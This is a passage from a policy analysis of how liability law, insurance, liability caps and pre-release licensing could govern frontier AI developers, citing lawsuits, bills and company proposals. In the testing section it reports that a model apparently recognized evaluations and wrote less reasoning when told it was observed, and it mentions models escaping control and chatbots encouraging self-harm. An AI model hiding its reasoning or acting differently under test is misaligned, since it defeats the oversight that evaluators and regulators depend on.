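Some victims would get nothing even if the developer was plainly at fault. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued a gas company for income they lost after a months-long leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood. The California Supreme Court rejected the claims because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. By the same reasoning, a laundry that closed for lack of water could not recover its lost sales, although the water company could recover for its broken pumps. The developer would then be liable in negligence for only part of the harm from a large attack.

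Juries may also blame the user. In the experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors shifted fault from generative AI systems to the people using them. Suppose a careless operator, not an extortionist, had caused the $40 million loss, and a jury put 70 percent of the fault on the operator and the rest on the developer. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $12 million, and the water company would have to seek the other $28 million from an operator who may have little money. The study recommends *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault, but concedes that this could slow innovation by small developers.

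*Product liability* makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. In California, a plaintiff can prove that a design is defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Neither route requires proof that the engineers were careless, and both customers and bystanders can sue. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide, rely on the consumer-expectations route, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

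Courts developed product liability rules for physical goods such as cars, and have often refused to apply them to services or ideas. Google argued in May that these rules are unsuitable for a chatbot's constantly changing outputs, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A plaintiff in California also cannot sue a developer merely for failing to build something safer sooner. In August 2026 the state's Supreme Court ruled 6–1 that the drug company Gilead owed no duty to users of a nondefective HIV drug when it decided whether and when to develop a possibly safer one. Mondaq's *No Defect, No Duty* predicts that manufacturers in many industries will rely on the decision. The ruling should matter less in a case like the water company's, where the plaintiff claims that the model was dangerous when the developer released it. But it would help a developer that had put off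 research into safer kinds of model, and that choice may greatly affect catastrophic risk.

A third possibility is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Courts usually ask whether an activity is uncommon and whether it remains highly dangerous even with reasonable care. The plaintiff could argue that training frontier models is uncommon because only a few companies do it. But a developer would reply that people use its models every day without physical harm, and that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The plaintiff could quote the developer's own warnings about its technology. No court is known to have accepted this theory for AI, and Weil describes it as a change to current law, which requires proof of negligence.

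### How courts have ruled so far

In the best-known ruling, from May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let almost all of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI proceed. Garcia had sued the company, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In defenses quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that its app was a service, that product liability did not cover ideas, and that it had no legal duty to her son. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, Conway held that the app was a product as long as the defect lay in its design and not in the ideas it expressed.

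Conway's distinction would help some victims of frontier AI more than others. The water company could argue that the model was defective because it could take over industrial equipment and nothing stopped it. A person poisoned by someone who followed a chatbot's instructions would have a harder case, because the developer would describe the instructions as ideas.

The judge also wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, which weakened the company's First Amendment defense. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she was wrong. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. No higher court reviewed her reasoning, because Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and several other families.

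California judges have been less receptive to product liability. In March 2026 a jury there found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing features that addicted young users. The jury never considered product liability, because the court had ruled that social media platforms are not products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict still helps people suing AI companies, because it shows that a jury will blame software design for psychological harm. Plaintiffs less directly harmed have done worse. In November a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

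The largest group of chatbot cases is in San Francisco, where a judge coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Most of the victims were users. One exception was Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly convinced him that she was spying on him. Her estate's suit comes closest to a frontier AI accident, because it concerns what a developer owes to a third party whom a user attacks.

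The son's estate has sued separately in federal court. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt that case, noting that encouraging a user to harm himself and encouraging him to harm someone else raise different questions (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He allowed the two cases to proceed at the same time but did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

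A Florida federal court may answer the question of liability to strangers sooner. Victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and their families allege that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). It also argues that it could not have known of the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too.

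If the court accepts OpenAI's argument about factual information, developers will have a strong defense when a model helps a user with a weapon by providing material already in textbooks. The defense would be weaker if the model had planned or carried out an attack.

Private suits can also occasionally prevent harm. In April a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, and the judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But she could name the person who threatened her, whereas nobody can identify the future victims of a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

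There is some evidence that lawsuits make companies more careful. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters after families sued. Politicians and regulators were also pressing the company, so the change cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

### When the harm is more than the developer can pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but its filing listed assets of only $50 million to $100 million, according to RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, so it is unclear how much lawsuits contributed. Anyone with a new claim must now compete with its other creditors. The families who sued earlier had also sued Google, which is far richer and had paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal with the startup,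 according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

A developer that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

If the developer can pay at most $100 billion, its expected payment is

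0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

A $200 million safety measure that halved the chance of a disaster, and so saved society $500 million in expected harm, would be well worth buying. But if it saved the developer only $50 million, a developer that considered only its own costs would not buy it. The measure would pay for itself for the developer only if the developer could lose at least $400 billion in a disaster.

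Strict liability does not solve this problem, because a company that has run out of money pays nothing more under any rule. Negligence can do slightly better. If courts were certain to treat skipping the measure as careless, buying it would free the developer from the whole $100 million instead of half, but that is still less than $200 million.

The larger the disaster, the more developers are judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it but many startups could not. His figures are out of date, since he put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, a small fraction of what it is now. The largest startups could now probably survive a $20 billion judgment by raising more money,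 but liability for a $1 trillion harm would still ruin them.

Trout also doubts that the main problem is developers' inability to pay damages. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thinks they would not, because they are racing for a market they consider enormously valuable. This is a guess about two people, but the incentive he describes is real. If a week's delay costs more than the expected damages, a developer may release a model early even though it could pay for all the harm that might result.

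### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil proposes to address the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. He would do this through a new use of *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. When a model causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add an amount for the risk the developer took of causing a catastrophe it could never have paid for.

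In the example, the developer's expected payment is $900 million less than the expected harm. If the model is also expected to cause three smaller incidents that each do $10 million of harm, the developer must pay an extra $300 million for each one to make up the difference. It would then bear the full expected cost of its decision while it still had money to pay.

Weil's extra $300 million is 30 times the compensation in each case. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensation, and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, although the jury may consider the danger to them in judging how bad the conduct was. The $300 million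 conflicts with both decisions, because of its size relative to compensation and because it is for danger to everyone else. A legislature could tax the developer for the risk instead, but officials would then have to put a price on that risk, which liability is supposed to leave to courts and companies.

Even punitive damages within the usual limit would help. If they were nine times compensation, each incident would cost the developer $100 million, and all three would cost $300 million. With the $100 million it expects to pay for a catastrophe, the total would be $400 million. If the safety measure halves the number of small incidents as well as the catastrophic risk, it saves the developer $200 million, which equals the cost of the measure. But courts would have to award the maximum every time to produce that saving, and most states allow punitive damages only for conduct worse than ordinary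 negligence. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

Courts would also struggle to calculate the award. The extra sum would be $300 million per incident if a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, but $30 million if it is 1 in 10,000, and nobody knows which is right. Each side would hire experts to defend a different number, and courts would have no record of past catastrophes to check those numbers against.

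Worse, developers might prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a $200 million filter would halve the small incidents but not reduce the catastrophic risk. At 30 to 1, the filter would save the developer $465 million but save society only $15 million. The developer would buy it, and regulators would lose the warnings that the prevented incidents would have provided. The real safety measure, if it affected only the catastrophic risk, would still save the developer just $50 million.

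Weil accepts this objection in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal. He would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm also tends to prevent the catastrophic one. A model that escaped its developer's control and damaged a few computers would then lead to a large award, while one that gave a customer bad tax advice would not. This is sensible, but the court would have to estimate another number. Developers would also have more reason to hide near misses or settle them privately.

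### Compulsory insurance

A law could also make developers buy insurance before they release a model. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky behavior and refuse cover if the developer skips important tests. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities and reserve punitive damages for risks that no insurer can cover.

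Developers already have some insurance, but it probably doesn't cover the most serious harms. Trout expects existing policies to pay for most of the small accidents seen so far, such as errors in a chatbot's answers. He considers it almost certain that they exclude acts resembling war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The policy held by the developer in the earlier example might therefore not cover an attack on a water company.

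Insurance would do little to change the developer's decision in the trillion-dollar example. A policy that added $20 billion to the $100 billion the developer could pay itself would have a fair price of $20 million. Halving the risk would cut that price by $10 million, so the safety measure would save the developer $60 million in all, still far less than its $200 million cost. The insurer could require the measure as a condition of cover, but it would be unlikely to do so to save itself only $10 million.

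Trout wants insurance for a different reason. A single insurer could impose the same minimum precautions on all developers, so none would fall behind by being careful. He proposes a specialized insurer, preferably owned by the developers together, that covers only catastrophic risks. He would also stop developers from meeting the insurance requirement through insurers they own individually, because such insurers would have little reason to be strict. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, though he states that his employer did not fund the research.

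Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but also insurers that charged too little to win customers or encouraged box-checking. Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem known as *moral hazard*. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that insurance settles who pays but not who was responsible, and argues that liability should depend on whether a company verified that its system stayed within its limits.

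### Liability caps and pooled cover

Nuclear power offers a model for risks too large for one insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a little over $160 million for each reactor. Together these layers provide about $16 billion, and the law caps liability at that amount. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers in Europe under the Paris Convention: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from a group of countries.

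Trout suggested a similar system for AI in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers would be strictly liable for certain defined catastrophes, nobody else would be liable for them, and the law would cap the developers' total liability. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or work out which of several companies to sue. But a business that carelessly connected a model to its machinery would owe nothing for any resulting catastrophe, so it would have less reason to be careful.

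Trout argues that bankruptcy already caps what developers pay, so victims would be better off with a legal cap set far above what a developer owns and backed by compulsory insurance. He thinks a cap much above $200 billion would reduce the number of models without producing more safety work. But a $200 billion cap would be too low in the trillion-dollar example, because even with that amount fully covered, the safety measure would save the developer $100 million, half of what it costs.

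*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) objects that a liability cap limits compensation but not harm. If a disaster costs $1 trillion and the cap is $200 billion, victims or taxpayers bear the other $800 billion. Sharing the cost would also be harder than in nuclear power, because the United States has more than 90 reactors but only a handful of large frontier developers. If five developers had to split $400 billion equally, each would owe $80 billion after an accident at any one of them. That could bankrupt a careful company for a competitor's mistake, although the risk would give all five a strong reason to watch one another.

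The table shows how much the developer would save by buying the $200 million measure under each rule. The figures are based on three expected incidents of $10 million each and insurance priced according to the risk.

| Rule | Saving if the measure halves only the catastrophic risk | Saving if it also halves the small incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages; developer can pay $100 billion | $50 million | $65 million |
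| The same, plus $20 billion of insurance | $60 million | $75 million |
| Punitive damages at 9 times compensation | $50 million | $200 million |
| Punitive damages at 30 times compensation | $50 million | $515 million |
| $200 billion cap, fully covered | $100 million | $115 million |
| $400 billion cap, fully covered | $200 million | $215 million |

Punitive damages work well if small incidents and catastrophes have the same causes. Otherwise, only a very large amount of insurance cover changes developers' decisions, and private insurers do not offer that much. Governments could provide it and charge developers for the risk, but they would need a way to measure that risk.

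### Changing liability by statute

The duty of reasonable care in California's vetoed SB 1047 resembled ordinary negligence law, but only the attorney general and certain other officials could have sued over a breach. The bill would also have let a court make a developer's affiliates pay if the developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also bar developers from using their terms of service to escape liability. If passed, the bill would settle the dispute in the Garcia and Florida State cases over whether a chatbot is a product. It would do little to help plaintiffs prove causation, and it would not address harms too large for developers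 to pay for. The bill is not known to have passed either house, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Other bills would reduce liability in exchange for safety work. California's SB 813, as debated in 2025, would have protected developers from some injury suits if a private body approved by the state had certified their models. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish technical details. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability even for a catastrophe, unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly or had failed to publish safety reports. None of these protections is known to have become law.

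Under a safe harbor, a developer knows in advance what it has to do. But it will spend no more to qualify than the liability it would avoid. In the trillion-dollar example, that liability is $100 million, so the developer would not buy the $200 million measure. A safe harbor with cheaper conditions would attract developers but would also remove their reason to do more. SB 3444 was an extreme case, since publishing a report costs little and does not make a model safer.

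The next Congress may return to AI liability. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group has asked for AI liability rules.

The European Union has gone further on product liability and given up on negligence. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software and AI systems as products, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* notes. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. If the technology makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them once the victim shows that they are likely. Courts can also order the company to disclose evidence. The company owes the victim the same amount even if a third party contributed to the harm. Developers can still defend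 themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may often be true of a new model.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim compensation, so it would cover a family in a case like *Raine* but not the water company, whose pumps are business property.

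A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped more kinds of victims win negligence claims by letting courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European water company would therefore have to rely on its own country's negligence law, and would usually have to prove that link.

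## Is a license before release warranted?

Liability does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, and the penalties in the state laws are too small to make up for this. A license avoids both problems because the authority can withhold permission before release and does not have to collect money afterward. A developer that releases a model without a license can hardly hide the release. Governments have long controlled drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors by requiring permission first. Whether licensing suits AI depends mainly on what tests can reveal about a model and what is lost by waiting for the results.

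### How a licensing system would work

A licensing law first has to define which models need a license. Most proposals base this on the number of computing operations used in training, as the state laws do. A law could also require testing models' abilities, so that a smaller model would need a license if it could, for example, break into well-defended computers.

Developers often change a model after release, and an agency could not review every change. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislators, would require a new safety report only if a model is materially more capable in a dangerous area than the developer's earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards. A licensing law could use the same rule to decide when a new version needs its own approval.

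To get a license, the developer would submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release in a particular way. It would include test results, a description of the safeguards and attempts to break them, and a plan for monitoring users. Suppose the developer in the earlier example ran the test on industrial control systems after all, and the model broke into two of ten simulated plants.

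The developer knows its model best but wants it approved, so the agency would also need tests by someone else. Government staff or private organizations licensed by the government could run them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that private testers are useful when there is too much testing for the government to do itself, but that there are only about five frontier developers.

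Under a licensing regime, the developer would bear the burden of proof. If the results were inconclusive, the model would stay unreleased, whereas an attorney general who sues with inconclusive evidence loses and the model stays on sale. The legislature would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because no developer could prove that a model poses none. The law could require proof that the model does not substantially raise the chance of a catastrophe above what existing tools allow. Regulators would also have to watch for small increases that added up to a large one.

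A deadline protects the developer from an agency that never decides, but the law must specify what happens if the agency misses it. Under American drug law, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. But it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes.

In the example, the agency could refuse a license because the model endangers infrastructure, because tests were missing, or because thieves could easily copy the model. It could instead approve a limited release, perhaps only to power and water companies that want to test their own defenses.

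A developer could appeal a licensing decision within the agency and then in court. Judges usually accept an agency's scientific judgment if the agency explains it well. An ordinary appeal could outlast a model's commercial life, so developers would need a fast procedure. The agency could also suspend or revoke a license if new dangers came to light. That would work for a model on the developer's own computers but not for copies that users had downloaded.

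Finally, the law should say whether a license protects the developer from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court barred many suits over FDA-approved medical devices in 2008, but a year later it allowed suits over the warnings on approved drugs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulation in addition to liability, and he does not want compliance alone to protect companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and endorses this view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

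### A model, a company or a training run

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. An airline needs a further certificate before it can carry passengers.

Licensing a model resembles approving an aircraft design. The agency can test the actual product, but users may later change what it can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) observes that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, and their risks depend partly on that software and on the computing power used to run them. A model could therefore pass review and become dangerous later, when someone connects it to better tools.

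Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate large developers as companies, as the law does with banks and insurers. They do not argue for licensing, but an agency could license companies on the same principle, by checking a developer's security, safety staff and internal procedures. Such a license would cover models the company uses only internally, and it would not delay each release. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, and officials would rarely dare to revoke its license because doing so might shut down its whole business.

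A license for a training run resembles the construction permit that a nuclear plant needs before its operating license. It comes early enough to prevent a dangerous model from being created, but the agency would have no model to test and would have to rely on the developer's plans and security and on how its previous model behaved. California's legislators faced the same problem when an early draft of SB 1047 asked developers to vouch for models they had not yet trained.

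### Drugs, aircraft and Chinese chatbots

Drug approval is a demanding form of prior review. The maker must show that a drug is safe and provide substantial evidence from controlled trials that it works. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, puts the usual time from drug candidate to approval at seven to eight years, far longer than a frontier model stays current. Drug trials begin with a few dozen volunteers and expand to thousands of patients. A developer can release a model gradually too, but a small release will probably miss a rare catastrophe, though it reveals common failures.

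Amodei prefers the FAA as an example. Its rules require that any failure capable of destroying an airliner be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this probability from the known failure rates of parts such as valves and sensors, but nobody has comparable figures for AI models.

The FAA leaves much of the detailed checking to the manufacturers' own employees. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing changed it. So the power to revoke approval worked only after two disasters, and a regulator of frontier AI may not get a chance to correct a mistaken approval.

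China already reviews AI services before launch. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to assess its security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officially this is only a filing, but in practice companies wait for the authorities to accept it. A 2024 technical standard called for at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of them. By the end of that year, the authorities had listed 302 services.

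China's experience suggests that an industry can grow even when its products need review before release. It is poor evidence that review prevents catastrophes, because the review standard deals first with political content and the rules exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an influential early case for strict oversight in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They warned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, reporting duties and ways to enforce them, with licensing as one option.

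Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system in which a developer would need a regulator's approval before a very large training run and again before release, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterward. Salvador also names serious obstacles, including companies that release models without approval and the difficulty of specifying what a model must do to pass.

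The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set conditions for releasing a model but falls short of a license. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They could not release such a model without complying, but if they cooperated with the tests, they could release it whatever the results. The department would have 360 days to propose a permanent system, which might include licenses, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

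Violators would owe at least $1 million a day. This minimum would probably not hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update wrote that it would. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the minimum penalty would take roughly half a percent of it.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. According to Khan, who reproduces and criticizes it, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. A developer that rejected the advice would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan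 suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatically permitting the release.

Anthropic's framework followed eight days later. It covers developers that use more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Independent evaluators would assess four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. A government agency could act if:

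- required reports or evaluations were missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models, and in extreme cases could restrict models already in use. Amodei describes the government's role as blocking or reversing unsafe releases. But a developer would not need approval, and the agency would first have to find a violation, so the framework is not quite a license. One safeguard that Anthropic suggests would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If an evaluator wrongly judged a model safe, the agency would have no grounds to stop it, even if the government's scientists disagreed.

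In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed broader legislation. According to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the government could block training and internal use, as well as releases, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

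Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will fight for licensing before release. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he says the company's lobbyists have backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would let the government block models only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. No federal licensing bill is known to have passed either house of Congress as of early December 2026.

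| Proposal | Who evaluates the model | Power to stop a release | Control before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* (2024) | Regulator reviews tests | Yes; release needs approval | Large training runs need approval |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Department of Energy | Only if the developer does not cooperate | Developer must supply code, data and weights on request |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | CAISI | No | Outside assessors review internal use |
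| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Independent evaluators, with agency review | After a listed violation, perhaps only through a court | Risk reports cover some internal models |
| Amodei's plan (November 2026) | Government agencies or licensed testers | Yes, for unacceptable risk | Government can block training and internal use |

### Harm that nobody can undo

A license is most useful where harm is permanent. If a model helps someone create and release a virus, a court can award money to the families of the dead, but withdrawing the model will not stop the virus. Khan raises the same problem with OpenAI's plan, which relies on publicity and later liability to restrain a developer that ignores a warning. A license adds much less for ordinary harms. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the developer can correct it, and courts can award damages to the people who followed the advice.

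Skeptics answer that experts have been wrong about new models before. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam, and that the model now looks primitive. The warning is fair, because an agency might have blocked GPT-2, in which case the public would never have learned that the fear was exaggerated.

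But the evidence is better now, at least for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. An agency could base its decisions on demonstrated abilities like these instead of general fears about powerful models.

### What tests can and cannot show

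Suppose a model does something disastrous in one of every 1,000 tasks of a certain kind. Testers who ran 3,000 such tasks would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. They would need many more runs to rule out rarer failures.

Even a very large number of runs would prove little if the model behaved differently in tests. Testers found that OpenAI's Astra model recognized about half the time that it was being tested, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

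Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, conclude that case-by-case regulation is bound to fail. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." Their colleague Eli Lifland accepts that disputed judgments are unavoidable but wants the government to be able to block models. He argues that the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

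Tests are much better at revealing danger than at proving safety. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a power plant, it has that ability, but if it fails, it might have succeeded with better instructions. An agency could therefore refuse some dangerous models with confidence, but models like Astra are harder to decide. If the agency enforced the burden of proof strictly, it would have to refuse them, perhaps for years. If it relaxed the burden, it would approve models that nobody could show to be safe. A legislature that creates a license has to choose between these policies, even if it also calls for more testing.

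Better reporting after release can correct some mistakes. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, quoted in Biometric Update, wants both testing before release and reports of harm afterward. An agency could then suspend a license after a near miss. That would help with dangers that build up gradually, but not with a model whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

### Delay and foreign competitors

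Waiting for approval delays a model's benefits along with its risks. For instance, a model that can find flaws in hospital software could help the hospital's staff repair them. Pressure to avoid such delays can also weaken the review. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner warned in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that testing and approval just before a release could easily be rushed.

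An agency could shorten the wait by testing early versions of a model during development. This testing takes experts, and AI companies can pay them far more than the government can. Khan notes that a House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks hiring would strain this budget more than computing costs. Adequate funding would therefore do more to prevent delay than a strict deadline that forces the agency to guess.

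Opponents also fear that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. A license could apply to every model sold in the United States, including foreign ones, but it could not control what foreign companies sell elsewhere or what foreign governments build. However, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to imitate and worse methods to steal. This argument holds only while Chinese progress depends on American work.

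The size of the loss depends on what the government licenses. A 30-day review of a finished model costs a developer sales, but its researchers can keep working and use the model themselves. Delaying a training run slows the research itself. Concern about China is therefore a weak objection to a short release review but a much stronger one to long training delays without an international agreement.

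### Who would influence the agency?

Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than new competitors can. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. High thresholds reduce the disadvantage to new competitors, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford to apply for a license. But a startup would still face the full cost just as it became able to challenge the leading companies, as Khan remarks of OpenAI's plan.

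Developers' influence over the tests is a more serious danger. An agency would have to recruit from the few companies that have built frontier models, and many of those recruits might hope to return. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop some test methods with developers, using measurements the developers supply. Khan warns that this would let the industry shape what counts as dangerous, even under a neutral law. Publishing the methods, limiting moves between the agency and the companies, and giving public officials final authority would all help, but the government would still need the industry's knowledge.

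Politicians might also use a license to punish a company they disliked. Frazier (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, compared the Trump administration's action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 to an exercise of arbitrary power. The administration lifted the restrictions weeks later, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called its policy volatile. But the administration acted without a licensing law, so the lack of one does not protect companies. A statute could leave officials less discretion than they have now.

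Anthropic proposes that the agency treat equally capable models alike, ignore matters unrelated to the listed risks, and defend its decisions in court on a fast schedule. The speed matters as much as the standards, because a hostile official could make a company lose its lead by asking questions for two months, without ever refusing it a license.

### Danger before release

A release license does not address the dangers a model poses while it is still inside the company. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during testing. Toner adds that employees might misuse an unreleased model or adversaries might steal it. She favors assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them.

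Licensing releases could make this problem worse. A developer waiting for approval would have a powerful model that customers couldn't use yet, and a strong incentive to use it for its own research. Outside testing is also risky because testers may need a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators to protect such versions in proportion to the harm they could do.

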